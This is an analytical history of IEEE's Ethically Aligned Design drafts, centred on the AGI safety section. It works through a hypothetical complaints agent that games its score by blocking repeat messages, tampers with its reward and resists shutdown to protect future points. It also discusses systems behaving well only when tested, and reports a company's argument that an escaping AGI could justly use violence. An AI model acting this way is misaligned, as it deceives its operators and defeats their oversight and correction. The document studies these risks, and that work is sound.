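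These disclaimers let volunteers from companies help write bold recommendations without asking their employers' permission, and let the committees publish within a year instead of waiting for agreement. But they also meant that nobody could quote a recommendation as IEEE's view, or safely assume that everyone on the committee that proposed it agreed with it.

### The general principles

IEEE's *General Principles* chapter, from Winfield's committee, lists four principles: human benefit, responsibility, transparency, and education and awareness. They apply to both software and robots.

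Under the principle of human benefit, AI systems should respect human rights and must be "verifiably safe and secure" for as long as they operate. If one causes harm, it must always be possible to find the root cause. The committee on embedding values acknowledged that even the designers of some machine-learning systems could not guarantee their reliability. Taken literally, the principle would have ruled out such systems, but the General Principles committee made a milder recommendation, for standards and regulatory bodies to oversee safety assurance and accident investigations.

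The committee wanted legislatures and courts to clarify who is liable for an autonomous system. It also proposed that the makers or users of a system register its intended use, training data, algorithms and "reward function", the quantity a learning system is trained to maximise. An inspector could then use the register to see whether a hiring system had learned from biased records, or whether a video service maximised only viewing time.

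The committee defined a transparent system as one in which people can discover how and why it made a particular decision. The information they need depends on their role. For users, a care robot might have a "why-did-you-do-that button" that would make it explain its last action. A certification agency would need the algorithms and evidence of how they were verified, and an accident investigator would need stored sensor data, like that in an aircraft's flight recorder. The committee recommended standards with measurable levels of transparency, which led to one of the first standards projects.

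The button is an attractive idea, but a robot could give a plausible explanation that was not the real cause of its action. A flight recorder avoids this problem but may not show why a neural network turned a given input into a given action. An investigator might need both, and even together they might not explain what happened.

The last principle, education and awareness, deals with misuse, such as hacking or manufacturers exploiting vulnerable customers. The committee suggested that police officers give workshops on safe AI, much as they already gave safety talks in schools.

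### How to embed a community's values

The second committee tried to describe how engineers could build human values into a machine. Because it could not say how a computer would represent a value, it worked with norms, which it defined as instructions to act in specific ways in specific contexts. For example, "be kind" is a value, while "knock before you enter a bedroom" is a norm. The committee thought that a machine with all of a community's norms would probably also reflect the community's values. It proposed identifying the norms of the community that the system will affect, implementing them, and then evaluating the result.

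If a retirement home wanted a robot that fetches drinks, reminds residents to take their medicine and calls for help when someone falls, the designers would begin by finding out what the residents and staff expect of one another. Unlike laws, customs are not written down, so researchers would have to interview people and watch carers at work. They might learn that carers knock before entering, never discuss a resident's health in front of visitors and give one reminder about medicine before leaving the person alone. The committee thought a universal list of norms unrealistic. A hospital might well want its robot to be more insistent about medicine, and a self-driving car would need different norms altogether.

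Norms also conflict, a problem the committee called "moral overload". For example, a resident with a drinking problem might ask the robot for whisky. She has a right to run her own life, but her children and the nurses want the robot to refuse. The IEEE draft refers readers to polls by the Open Roboethics initiative on this question, in which respondents' answers depended on who owned the robot. The committee recommended following the values shared by the larger groups of stakeholders, even against the wishes of the designer or client, and writing down the reasons. In this case the resident would probably be outvoted. But the committee also asked designers to pay special attention to vulnerable people, which could mean protecting her from alcohol or protecting her choice from being overruled by the majority. The committee's method therefore requires designers to address the conflict and explain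 their choice without determining what they should choose.

Next, the designers have to build the norms into the robot. In a top-down approach, they could write explicit rules, such as "serve the drink unless the care plan forbids it, and if you refuse, say why". In a bottom-up approach, the robot would learn from examples, though it might also pick up the carers' bad habits. Another technique, which Winfield had helped to develop, gives the robot a simulator to predict the consequences of each possible action before it chooses one. The committee described these options and recommended only that "research on this front should be encouraged". This accurately reflected the state of the field in 2016, but it gave designers almost no guidance on the hardest step.

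Finally, the designers evaluate the robot, first in a safe setting with users and then throughout its service. They check whether its norms are compatible with the residents' norms, though the two need not be identical. Residents may want sympathy from a nurse but find it false in a robot, and they may expect a robot, but not a nurse, to sacrifice itself to save a person. The committee also wanted to measure trust, because people can trust a robot too much or too little. It recommended "real-time disclaimers", which alert users when the robot's confidence in what it is doing drops.

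Winfield and colleagues describe a fictional accident in which such a disclaimer fails. An elderly woman's care robot loses its connection to the sensors in her home and says so aloud, but she probably does not understand the problem. The robot then fails to detect her fall. Its warning was true, but she would have been better off if it had messaged a maintenance engineer.

### Two meanings of "aligned"

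*Ethically Aligned Design* uses "aligned" to describe a system that follows the norms of the people it affects, whereas in AI safety, alignment usually means getting a highly capable system to pursue what its operators intend. The committee grouped the two together, listing "value alignment", "safe AI" and "friendly AI" alongside "machine ethics" as names for one emerging field.

A system can be aligned with its operator's intentions but not with the norms of the people it serves. If the manager of the retirement home ordered the robot to report every drink to the residents' families, a robot that obeyed would do what the manager intended but break a norm that the residents cared about. The committee's method shows clearly why the remedy is to consult the residents and limit what the manager can order.

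Suppose everyone agrees on what the robot should do, and the engineers train it to maximise the residents' approval. It learns that residents give higher ratings when it doesn't mention the pills they have missed, so it stops mentioning them. More interviews about norms would not have prevented this, because the training rewarded something different from what the engineers wanted.

The evaluation step ought to expose a fault like this in a simple robot, especially because the committee recommended adversarial tests, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Tests are less reassuring for a much more capable system, which might behave well when it could tell it was being tested and differently elsewhere. Norms also help least in situations that no community has met before, which a very capable system would be more likely to create. The draft left the more general problem to its AGI committee.

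### Autonomous weapons

The weapons committee wrote the draft's most forceful section. The committee defined autonomy narrowly, as the delegation of decisions to a machine, and pointed out that the autonomy it was worried about was no more complicated than a chess program's. Both kinds of machine act in situations for which no human has made a decision in advance, so a weapon would not have to be highly intelligent to be dangerous.

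The idea of human control was already hard to apply to some existing weapons. Systems such as Iron Dome detect and intercept incoming missiles within seconds, which leaves the operator little to decide except when to switch them off. Even a weapon that needs an operator's permission to fire raises difficulties, because a school bus may drive up to the target if the operator takes several minutes to agree. The committee wanted militaries, humanitarian organisations and others to work out how long a permission should last and how many attacks it should cover.

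The committee most feared the scale at which autonomous weapons could kill. An army needs many soldiers to carry out a massacre, and some may refuse, but one person could launch thousands of weapons that choose their own targets. The committee concluded that such weapons could become "scalable weapons of mass destruction". A warlord might use them to kill people selected by their Facebook profiles, DNA or looks. The committee also expected opposing weapons to react to each other faster than commanders could understand, as trading programs had done in the "flash crash" of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes.

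The committee recommended "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. It said that weapons without such control should be prohibited and that designing autonomous weapons to target people was unethical. It would still have allowed semi-autonomous weapons, in which an operator controls the critical functions, and defensive systems that attack only objects. In other recommendations, the committee assumed that engineers would keep building autonomous weapons. It said manufacturers should know their customers, limit ammunition and mark each weapon, inside and out, so that investigators could identify who had deployed it. These are reasonable precautions if a prohibition fails, but a reader could easily take them as permission to build the weapons.

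The committee also wanted to close a gap in professional codes, which covered members' behaviour but seldom the things they made. It proposed that codes govern a member's choice to work on technologies "deemed threatening to humanity". Its main example was weapons, but the wording would also cover a dangerous general AI. The draft did not specify who would decide which technologies were threatening, and because it was not itself a code, it created no new rule against IEEE members designing autonomous weapons.

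### Who wrote the draft

The organisers acknowledged that most of their members were from North America and Europe, although they came from every continent but one. They said they needed more people from elsewhere, and the economics committee listed the weak representation of developing countries as a separate issue. The group was fairly mixed in other respects. Winfield reckoned that 40% were women, and he was pleased to find philosophers, lawyers, diplomats and PhD students among the engineers.

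The imbalance mattered more for this document than it would have for a standard on batteries, because the second committee's whole method was based on the claim that norms differ between communities. The General Principles committee asked for respect for both human rights and cultural diversity, which can conflict. For example, a community might expect a household robot to take orders only from men. A designer who simply identified and implemented the community's norms would build the robot that way, but the methods committee treated human rights as a primary form of human values, which implies that the designer should refuse.

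## What the first draft said about AGI and superintelligence

The first draft of *Ethically Aligned Design* devotes seven of its 136 pages to AGI and superintelligence. The section had to persuade engineers to think about systems that nobody had built. Much of it is technical advice to research teams, and the rest is about how their employers and the wider field should behave.

### The committee

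The committee had six members in December 2016, fewer than any of the other seven committees. One co-chair, Malo Bourgon, was chief operating officer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. He trained as an engineer and was still co-chair in 2019, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Beneficial AGI Participants* (2019). The other co-chair, Richard Mallah, directed AI projects at the Future of Life Institute and led research at a software company.

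Mallah joined the initiative's founding team in December 2015, according to the Future of Life Institute's biography, *Richard Mallah*. He was co-chair by 13 December 2016, when an IEEE membership list named him in that role, and he chaired the weapons committee at the same time. Long Now Boston's undated biography, also titled *Richard Mallah*, describes him as a former chair of the weapons committee and a current co-chair of the AGI committee.

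Bart Selman, who had co-chaired AAAI's 2009 panel, was also a member. So were Paul Christiano, a doctoral student at Berkeley who wrote about AI safety, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer security researcher at the University of Louisville. Yampolskiy had co-written a survey of proposals for dealing with catastrophic risk from AGI (Sotala and Yampolskiy (2014), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*). The sixth member, Carrick Flynn, was a research assistant at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and was working with its director, Nick Bostrom, on what superintelligence would require of governments (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*). None of the six worked for a company trying to build AGI, although researchers at such companies were the people the committee most needed to persuade.

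MIRI (2016) reported in a newsletter that Bourgon had moderated a workshop on general AI and superintelligence at the initiative's first meeting, almost certainly the one in The Hague that August. The one-sentence notice includes no conclusions. The committees had gone to The Hague to revise their chapters, so the workshop probably discussed the section's text, but no particular recommendation can be traced to it. MIRI later told its supporters that it had "helped draft" the section.

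### Why capability makes mistakes worse

The committee's first issue was that unintended behaviour becomes more dangerous as systems become more capable. Engineers usually give a learning system an objective function, a quantity to maximise. If that quantity differs from what they want, they have misspecified the objective, but the difference may not matter until the system is good at maximising the quantity.

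Suppose an online shop has an AI agent that handles complaints for 480 minutes a day. The shop wants the agent to solve customers' problems, but that is hard to measure, so the engineers award one point for each complaint it closes. Solving a problem takes 24 minutes, which allows 20 a day. Sending a stock reply and closing the complaint takes four minutes, which allows 120 a day and solves nothing. The agent learns to send stock replies, and 30 of the 120 customers write again. When the engineers notice, they change the formula:

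score = complaints closed − 5 × customers who write again.

Stock replies now earn 120 − 150 = −30 points, so the agent goes back to solving problems. Later the shop installs a more capable agent that can also edit the website. It discovers that it can make the complaint form reject a second message from the same customer.

| What the agent does | Complaints closed | Customers who write again | Score under the first formula | Score under the second formula | Problems solved |
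|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves each problem | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Sends stock replies | 120 | 30 | 120 | −30 | 0 |
| Sends stock replies and blocks second messages | 120 | 0 | 120 | 120 | 0 |

The second formula works for an agent that can only answer messages. With the more capable agent, the same formula reduces the number of problems solved from 20 to zero. This happens because the new agent has more options and the engineers didn't think of the one that scores best, not because the agent bears the customers ill will.

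The committee took several other failures from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper that Dario Amodei, Christiano and four colleagues had released in June 2016. One was reward tampering, in which a system tries to gain control of the channel that delivers its reward. The complaints agent might get into the database that holds its score and enter a large number, and would then have no reason to deal with customers.

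Distributional shift occurs when a system works in conditions that differ from those in which it learned. If the agent has learned from complaints about late parcels and the shop starts selling medicines, it may offer a voucher to someone who has received the wrong dose. Unsafe exploration is a danger in reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow. The agent may refund every customer to find out what happens. That would cost the shop some money, but a system that experimented the same way with a power grid could black out a city on its first attempt.

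The committee took its most contentious claim from papers by the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro (2008) and Bostrom (2012), who argued that sufficiently capable systems would, by default, try to acquire resources and preserve themselves, almost regardless of what they were built to do. The committee called these aims "convergent instrumental subgoals". They are instrumental because the system pursues them as a means to something else, and convergent because many different goals lead to them.

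If the complaints agent expects to earn 20 points a day for another ten days, being switched off tonight would reduce its total by 200 points. Preventing the shutdown would therefore raise its total, as long as doing so used up fewer than 200 points. The agent can reach this conclusion without an instinct for survival, and so could a system that designed bridges. The same reasoning applies to acquiring money and computing power, which are useful for most purposes.

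This argument applies only to a system that plans ahead, understands that people can switch it off and has some way to stop them. A spam filter meets none of these conditions. The argument also assumes that the system is designed to maximise its total score over time. A system that maximised only its score on the current message would lose nothing by being switched off afterwards. The committee said only that sufficiently capable systems were "likely by default" to behave this way, and it gave no examples from existing systems.

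It also made an exception for systems whose objective explicitly discourages such behaviour. That exception may matter little, because engineers would also have to specify the penalty for resisting shutdown, and a capable agent might get round it as easily as the shop's agent got round the penalty for repeat complaints.

For all these problems, the committee recommended that teams put "significantly more effort" into safety research as capabilities grow. It also asked them to develop a "safety mindset", a phrase adapted from the security expert Bruce Schneier. Most engineers think about how to make a product work, whereas security specialists also think about how someone could make it fail. Before adding the penalty, an engineer with that habit might have asked what else would reduce the number of repeat complaints. The committee thought teams could learn about these problems by studying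 adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a system, such as a panda photograph altered slightly so that a program labels it a gibbon.

### The technical goals

The IEEE draft sets five goals for every AI research team. The most general is to contribute to research on problems such as those in Amodei and colleagues' paper. The committee also pointed to work by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley, in which a robot starts without a fixed objective. It is uncertain about what a person wants and tries to find out from the person's behaviour. A complaints agent of this kind might treat the score as evidence of what the shop wants and ask before blocking any messages.

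The AGI committee also wanted transparency. The General Principles committee had asked for explanations of particular decisions, but the AGI committee wanted developers to understand a system well enough to know beforehand that it would avoid the failures above, even if its abilities grew quickly or it moved from a small test into the wider world. The shop can't use a record of why the complaints agent sent a particular stock reply to predict how the agent will behave once it can edit the website. The committee wanted both theoretical research and better debugging tools to make this level of understanding possible.

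Another goal was to build secure environments for developing and testing potentially unsafe systems, and to share tools for confining them. Some of this work had already begun. MIRI (2016) reported that participants in its recent series of talks and workshops had built safety test environments for the OpenAI Gym, a public collection of practice tasks for reinforcement learning.

The committee also wanted systems to "fail gracefully". For example, if a customer wrote about a wrong dose, a complaints agent that fails gracefully would detect that the message is unlike anything in its training data and pass it to a person. The committee cited a 2016 paper on anomaly detection, which means spotting rare patterns in data, as an example of how to do this. It also wanted systems to fail gracefully if their own abilities suddenly increased, but gave no example for that case.

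The remaining goal was corrigibility, a term from a 2015 paper by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Stuart Armstrong and Eliezer Yudkowsky. A corrigible system lets its operators shut it down and modify it. The committee wanted such a system to help its operators if either task was difficult, or at least not to resist.

Rewarding the system for being shut down would not fully achieve this. Suppose again that the complaints agent expects to earn *V* = 200 points if it stays on, and that the engineers award it *C* points if they switch it off. The agent prefers to stay on if *C* is less than 200 and to be switched off if *C* is more than 200, in which case it might insult customers until somebody switches it off. It is indifferent only if *C* = *V*. Soares and colleagues examined a more careful version of this idea and found that an indifferent agent doesn't resist shutdown but has no reason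 to help with it either, so it might not tell anyone if the off switch breaks. They concluded that the problem was unsolved.

Armstrong and Laurent Orseau made some progress in May 2016 by showing that certain learning methods do not teach an agent to avoid interruptions, or can be altered so that they don't. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar bios* (2017) describes Armstrong's work on interruptibility as a collaboration with DeepMind, so at least one company trying to build AGI was interested. The committee's recommendation, "Ensure that AI systems are corrigible", made sense only as a direction for research, although it reads like an instruction, because nobody in 2016 knew how to ensure this for a very capable system.

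### Why safety had to come early

The second issue was that retrofitting safety might be difficult. The committee thought that the way a system was developed would greatly affect how hard it was to align with its operators' interests. Its example of the difficult extreme was the human brain, which natural selection produced by hill climbing, keeping small changes that worked and discarding those that didn't. The brain is very hard to understand, and the committee wrote that rebuilding one so that people could trust it with great power would be "quite an engineering feat". At the other extreme, the committee imagined a perfectly rational and understandable machine. It expected real systems to fall in between.

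A second analogy came from C, a programming language from the early 1970s. In C, a piece of text is a row of characters with a zero at the end, and the computer does not store the length separately. A program that copies the text without checking the available space keeps going until it reaches the zero. If the program has set aside space for eight characters and the text has 12, the extra ones overwrite whatever is next in memory. An attacker can exploit this "buffer overflow" to take control of the program. If the designers of C had stored the length at the start, a program could easily have checked whether the text would fit before copying it. They marked the end with a zero instead because it was elegant and saved memory, and in 2016 buffer overflows were still among the most common and damaging software vulnerabilities.

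The analogy supports the claim that early choices are hard to reverse, because an enormous amount of software depended on C by the time its weakness became obvious. It is less helpful as a guide to action, because C's designers could have stored the length, as other languages already did, while an AI team in 2016 had no comparable safer alternative. The most successful AI systems of the time relied on deep learning. The committee classed the method behind it, gradient descent, as a kind of hill climbing, a process it had just compared to natural selection.

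The committee recommended that teams building systems intended to become highly capable choose a development method that would make the system easy to align. This could have meant abandoning deep learning or learning to understand the systems it produces. People in the field disagreed about which was more promising. MIRI was relatively pessimistic about aligning advanced AI without methods that had a firmer theoretical basis than the machine learning of the day, whereas Amodei and colleagues had set out problems that researchers could work on within machine learning. The committee cited both and did not choose between them. That was reasonable given how little anyone knew, but it meant that a team could follow the recommendation only by joining the research.

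### Safe by design

The committee also told teams to make potentially dangerous systems "safe by design", meaning that if everything went according to plan, the systems would be safe without any extra precautions. A system with strong incentives to manipulate its operators does not qualify, even if restrictions on its actions prevent it from doing so. The committee related this idea to what Christiano called "scalable AI control". Fallenstein had told a meeting of the American Physical Society that people would need to design such systems for safety "from the ground up" (Fallenstein (2015), in *Beneficial Smarter-than-human Intelligence*).

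The first draft treated confinement, monitoring and limits on a system's actions as fail-safes, not as the first line of defence. If a system's instrumental goals give it an incentive to get past a barrier, the barrier has to hold against a capable system for as long as that system runs, and a single oversight by the developers may be enough to let it through. If the system has no such incentive, a gap in the barrier may do no harm. For example, a shop can safely let an agent edit its website if the agent's only goal is to solve problems.

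Selman had earlier suggested that a separate AI module might monitor another system as it ran. The committee kept monitors but treated them as a backup. It still wanted teams to use every appropriate precaution, because developers can be wrong about the goals a system has learned. The difficulty with the rule is that a system's incentives are harder to verify than a physical safeguard such as a lock. A team that believes its system is safe by design may be tempted to put less work into the fail-safes, which are most useful when that belief is wrong.

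### Review boards

The third issue was that researchers would face harder ethical and technical questions as their systems became more capable. These included how the systems might harm users and the public, and whether an AI system, or a being in a simulation it runs, could deserve moral consideration. The committee added that researchers have cognitive biases and may be too optimistic about their own work.

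The committee's main proposal was that organisations trying to build very capable and autonomous systems should set up review boards of impartial experts from different fields. The idea drew on a 2013 paper by Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox. A board would follow a project from the beginning, and the organisation would decide in advance which events called for a special review. The committee's examples were a system dramatically outperforming expectations, improving itself rapidly or failing to be corrigible.

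Setting triggers in advance is the best part of the proposal. Suppose a team expects its next system to solve about 30% of a set of programming problems, and agrees before training that any result above 60% will bring in the board. If the system then solves 70%, the team cannot decide in the excitement of the moment that the result is nothing to worry about. The surprise is also useful information, because a team that was badly wrong about what its system could do may be equally wrong about what it will do next. The agreement would have to be in writing, or the team could claim it had expected 70% all along.

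The committee compared its boards to those that already existed in medicine and social science. In the United States, a federally funded medical study on human subjects needs approval from a review board, which can refuse it. Universities and hospitals usually appoint these boards themselves, so appointment by the organisation under review does not necessarily make a board ineffective. But a medical board's power comes from the law, and government inspectors can check how it works. The AGI committee described its boards as a "resource" that would "support and oversee" researchers. It did not propose letting them stop a project or publish their objections, or having anyone outside the organisation choose their members.

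An organisation could therefore appoint friendly experts, ignore them when they objected and replace them if they persisted. The committee asked for impartial members but proposed no rule to ensure impartiality, such as fixed terms or a limit on how many members could depend on the company for income. It also recommended boards partly because they protect organisations from legal liability and reputational damage. That gives a company a reason to set up a board, but also a reason to prefer one that records approval and asks few difficult questions.

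The IEEE draft names DeepMind and Lucid AI as companies that had already set up boards, and encourages others to do the same. It does not describe what either board had done. Its source for both is a 2015 magazine article by John Havens, the initiative's own executive director.

The committee also recommended designs that would turn out well even if the research team lacked "moral fortitude". This is hard to combine with corrigibility. A system that lets its operators modify it will also let dishonest operators do so, and one that refuses dishonest operators could also refuse honest ones who are trying to correct a fault. One possible compromise is a system that can always be shut down but can be changed in other ways only if several independent people agree. The committee did not discuss how developers should trade off corrigibility against independence from the operators' virtue.

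### Openness, dissent and the common good

The last issue the committee raised was that future AI might change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution had. It thought this could bring unprecedented prosperity, but said that a good outcome was not guaranteed without a concerted effort by AI researchers.

Academic AI researchers had a tradition of publishing openly, and the committee feared that this would weaken as companies did more of the work. It asked researchers to keep sharing safety research across companies and borders. For other results, it cited a 2016 paper by Bostrom on openness and recommended weighing the benefits of disclosure against the risks. The distinction is sensible, since a method for making systems corrigible helps everyone, while a method for making them much more capable also helps careless developers. However, some research can improve both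 safety and capability, such as a tool that shows why a system fails. The committee did not explain how a laboratory should treat such work.

The committee also asked institutions to encourage researchers to tell the wider research community, without fear of retribution, if they thought their laboratory was not following the best safety practices in the world. This goes further than a typical internal complaints procedure. But it relies on institutions to tolerate complaints about themselves, and a researcher who had signed a confidentiality agreement might break it by speaking. The committee mentioned neither legal protection nor any help that IEEE could give its own members. In 2016 there was also no agreed list of best practices for judging a laboratory.

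The section ends with the "common good principle" from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, under which people should build superintelligence only to benefit everyone and to serve "widely shared ethical ideals". Nearly anyone can accept this, which is useful in a norm for rival companies and countries, but it also makes violations hard to identify. A company could say that it was racing ahead for the benefit of humanity because its competitors were less responsible. The principle is also hard to reconcile with the conclusion of the committee on embedding values that norms differ between communities. Unlike a home robot, which can follow its own community's customs, a system that affected everyone could not follow every community's customs where they conflict.

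### How closely the section followed the research of 2016

The section is unusually up to date for a professional body's document. Of the 19 works it cites by named authors, eight date from 2016. The newest, an essay by Christiano on security and AI control, appeared on 15 October, less than two months before the draft. Several of these authors were in contact with MIRI that year. MIRI's newsletter lists talks by Christiano, Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Taylor at its 2016 colloquium. Taylor's talk had the same title as her paper *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, which the committee cites.

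The committee drew on a narrow range of sources. Its members wrote or co-wrote six of the 19 works, and people at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute wrote or co-wrote another eight. Some overlap was unavoidable in such a small field, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had authors from Google and OpenAI, but the committee cited nobody who doubted that AGI was coming or that it would be dangerous. Sceptics were easy to find, since AAAI's panel had published its doubts seven years earlier and one of the panel's chairs now sat on the committee. The committee explained how AGI could go wrong, but gave readers who shared the panel's doubts no argument that anyone would build it.

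MIRI's research was also controversial among people who took the risk seriously. Open Philanthropy, a large funder, recommended a $500,000 grant to MIRI despite "strong reservations" about its research. The work Open Philanthropy had reviewed was part of a highly theoretical programme called Agent Foundations. The IEEE section uses little from that programme apart from corrigibility, and researchers with no interest in MIRI's mathematics could have accepted most of the section's technical advice.

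The committee also did not mention human extinction, although it repeatedly cited Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who had written at length about the possibility that AI could cause it. It warned only of unsafe behaviour and "a very large impact". The omission was consistent with the initiative's aim of diminishing fear, and it may have made the section easier for an engineering society to publish. It also made the stakes less clear to anyone deciding how much to spend on safety, who would want to know whether the worst outcome was a failed product or the end of civilisation.

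### No thresholds and nobody to enforce them

Several recommendations applied only to certain systems, but the committee never defined which ones. It wrote of "potentially dangerous systems", "highly capable" systems and projects that aim at "very capable and autonomous" ones. It described AGI as a system that performs tasks as well as a human or better "in multiple arenas". A single program that beat the best players at both chess and Go would arguably qualify. A company that did not want a review board could claim that its system was not very capable yet, and the section gave no criterion for testing that claim.

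The lack of a numerical threshold is understandable, because nobody in 2016 had a good measure of general capability, and any fixed test score would probably have become obsolete within a few years. But the committee could have recommended a procedure instead, such as having every team publish a forecast of its system's abilities and name the result that would require a review. Without such a procedure, two laboratories could choose very different triggers for review, and the more cautious one would lose time to its competitor.

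A more serious weakness was that the draft named no one to enforce its recommendations. The committee addressed them to research teams, institutions and "the AI community", and hoped that review boards would follow standards from a group such as the Partnership on AI, which large technology companies had founded only that September. The IEEE draft could not bind anyone, but it could have recommended that somebody else impose binding rules, much as the weapons committee had called for a prohibition.

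The committee on design methods, whose section comes immediately before the one on AGI, proposed an independent, internationally coordinated body to check that ordinary products meet ethical criteria, both when companies release them and as they change afterwards. The AGI committee did not ask for such a body. The design committee drew on the lawyer Andrew Tutt's proposal for an agency that would oversee algorithms as the US Food and Drug Administration oversees medicines. The design committee's examples were parking software that cars download and Jibo, a companion robot whose makers promised that it could watch children.

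## Public comments and the second draft, 2017–2018

IEEE published the first draft of *Ethically Aligned Design* as a request for comments and received more than 200 pages of them. The second draft, published in December 2017, drew more than 300 pages. Some commenters thought AGI was a distraction from real engineering, while others wanted the initiative to take it more seriously. The AGI committee expanded its section in the second draft, but the document's opening overview treated the subject with suspicion.

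### How IEEE gathered the comments

Anyone could comment on the first draft by e-mail until 6 March 2017. IEEE promised to publish the comments by 10 April and to have the committees consider them at a meeting in Austin, Texas, on 5 and 6 June. *The IEEE Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2018) gives a deadline of 12 March 2018 for comments on the second draft. A later copy of the draft gives 7 May, so IEEE probably extended the deadline.

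IEEE changed only the font and spacing of the second-round comments before posting them. Their length is a poor guide to the range of opinion in them. IEEE's *EADv2 Feedback* lists 73 submissions, of which 16 came from teams of students at the University of Virginia. The other contributors included Intel, two civil liberties groups (the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Article 19) and GoodAI, a Czech company that was trying to build general AI. Neither DeepMind nor OpenAI submitted anything under its own name, although the section on general AI was addressed to organisations like them.

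At workshops in Japan, one participant asked IEEE to report which suggestions it had adopted. IEEE published a report on insights from the first round, *Becoming a Leader in Global Ethics*, by Sara Mattingly-Jordan, a member of the initiative. But readers can seldom trace a change in the text to a particular comment. One exception is the legal status of AI, a topic the initiative added partly because of feedback, according to *Ethical Robot Design v.2* (Dent-Spargo, 2018).

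### A complaint from an AGI company

The most hostile response to the AGI section came from Artificial General Intelligence Inc., whose research team published it online on 12 January 2017. The team mainly objected that nobody had shown AGI to be "anywhere close to existing". It argued that by treating AGI as a danger, IEEE would spread fear and slow an important technology. The team also accused IEEE of confusing research with engineering. It thought that makers of driverless cars should consider ethics because the cars can kill people, but that academic research on AGI put nobody at risk. It wanted rules for particular products and fewer limits on research.

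The team was right that the first draft contained no argument that AGI was near, but the AGI committee had not claimed that it was. The committee argued for starting early because safety might be hard to add later, which could be a good reason to begin decades in advance. The distinction between research and products is also less clear for AGI than for cars. A car in a laboratory is harmless as long as nobody drives it, but a capable learning system might do damage during training, for example if it has internet access.

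The team's second argument was that IEEE's approach would make AGI a slave. A system more intelligent than people would set its own goals, might resent its position and could escape human control. The team argued that, by human ethics, the system would then be justified in using violence. It proposed giving such a system the rights and duties of a person. It also objected to using human well-being as the measure of progress and preferred the survival of intelligence, whether human or machine.

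In making this argument, the company conceded much of what worried the AGI committee. If a superhuman system might fight its makers and win, someone should work out how to prevent this before building one. They disagreed about how to do so. The company imagined a machine that wants freedom and is held back by force, while the committee had advised against building such a machine because it wanted systems with no incentive to resist. A machine that has no wish to escape is not obviously a slave, though one could still ask whether it is right to create a mind with desires that suit its makers. The first draft had briefly raised the moral status of AI systems as an issue for review boards.

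The second draft contradicted the company's position on legal rights. IEEE's *Executive Summary* suggested that intelligent systems should be subject to property law, and that governments and industry should identify decisions that people must never delegate to these systems.

### Workshops in Japan

Arisa Ema and Katsue Nagakura organised workshops in Nagoya, Kyoto and Tokyo in April and May 2017 to collect opinions for the Austin meeting. The 44 participants came from universities, government, industry and the media. The IEEE Global AI Ethics Japan Committee's *IEEE Workshop in Japan 参加者からのコメント* (2017) lists each comment with the speaker's type of work, without reconciling them.

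Someone from the media found it odd that AGI was the fourth of eight subjects and suggested putting it last. Participants from government and computer science said the word "AGI" made the document seem to be about the future, and feared the document would lose its practical force. This complaint differs from the American company's, since a reader could believe that AGI is dangerous and still worry that a chapter on it would put off an engineer looking for advice on a credit-scoring program.

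Others defended the section. One academic in the humanities or social sciences thought it addressed fears the public already had, and another speaker gave examples, including AI that runs out of control because a person gave it the wrong instructions. Participants from computing and the media went further, saying the threats were real and the document should show them clearly. They cited a crisis in Greece and events at the Tokyo Stock Exchange, which they blamed on AI. These examples are weak evidence about AGI, since automated trading can cause trouble without being generally intelligent.

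A computer scientist complained that the section was too short-sighted and the committee's treatment too matter-of-fact, having expected AGI to be something much closer to a human being. In another discussion, a computer scientist described four stages of AI, ending with a system that copies itself in response to feedback from its environment. The speaker equated this last stage with the singularity and thought the technology was just beginning to enter it. Few researchers would have agreed in 2017, but the comment shows how much views within the field could differ.

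The most useful suggestion came from someone in industry, who wanted IEEE to distinguish AGI from other AI. Companies could then use ordinary machine learning without worrying about rules meant for AGI. A clear distinction would also have helped the AGI committee, because nobody could tell which projects needed a review board.

### Five new committees

IEEE released the second draft on 12 December 2017. IEEE reported that the initiative had grown from about 100 experts to more than 250, with new members from China, Japan, South Korea, India and Brazil. By its count, the issues and candidate recommendations had increased from over 80 to over 120. The mission now referred to every "stakeholder" instead of every "technologist", and IEEE added governments to the definition.

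Five new committees contributed sections. The one on affective computing covered machines that recognise, simulate or influence emotions, a subject that AAAI's panel had discussed in 2009. The committee worried that a machine could cause harm by amplifying or damping people's feelings. For instance, a companion robot that flattered its owner whenever she thought of going out might make her happier but also lonelier. The mixed reality committee considered technology that blends computer-generated images and sounds with a person's surroundings. If two people in the same street see different shops and different news, they may find it hard to agree on what is there.

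The policy committee advised governments to support international legal norms, train experts, regulate for public safety and educate the public. It also wanted policies to help "attain research and development leadership". Countries cannot all lead, and a race for leadership gives each of them a reason to spend less time on safety. The AGI committee, by contrast, wanted researchers to share safety work across borders.

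The classical ethics committee drew on philosophical and religious traditions, and the well-being committee examined how to measure whether technology makes life better. Measures of profit and economic growth leave out much that people value, including health, friendships and surroundings. IEEE thought broader measures would help designers detect unintended harm.

Well-being also became one of five general principles, alongside human rights, accountability, transparency and awareness of misuse. In the first draft it had been the initiative's overall aim but not a separate principle. Under the new principle, designers were to "prioritize metrics of well-being". One participant in Japan had already asked whether such a measure would have any value to a business. Karen Rivoire, a human resources specialist who commented on the second draft, welcomed the idea but asked what the baseline was.

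A further difficulty follows from the AGI committee's reasoning. A well-being survey is a useful check on a system as long as the system is not trying to raise the score. A capable system trained to maximise reported well-being might find it easier to influence the answers than to improve people's lives. Well-being metrics are also a poor guide to catastrophic risk, since people may be content until the catastrophe happens.

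### What changed in the AGI section

The AGI section grew from seven pages to ten, while the whole document roughly doubled in length from the first draft. The section kept the same four issues, with some changes in wording.

| Subject of the issue | First draft | Second draft |
|---|---|---|
| Unintended behaviour | More dangerous as systems optimise more complex objective functions, with more autonomy and in more domains | More dangerous as systems perform with more autonomy in more domains |
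| Timing of safety work | Retrofitting safety may be difficult | Designing for safety may be much harder late in development |
| Problems for researchers | Ethical and technical problems become more complex | Essentially the same |
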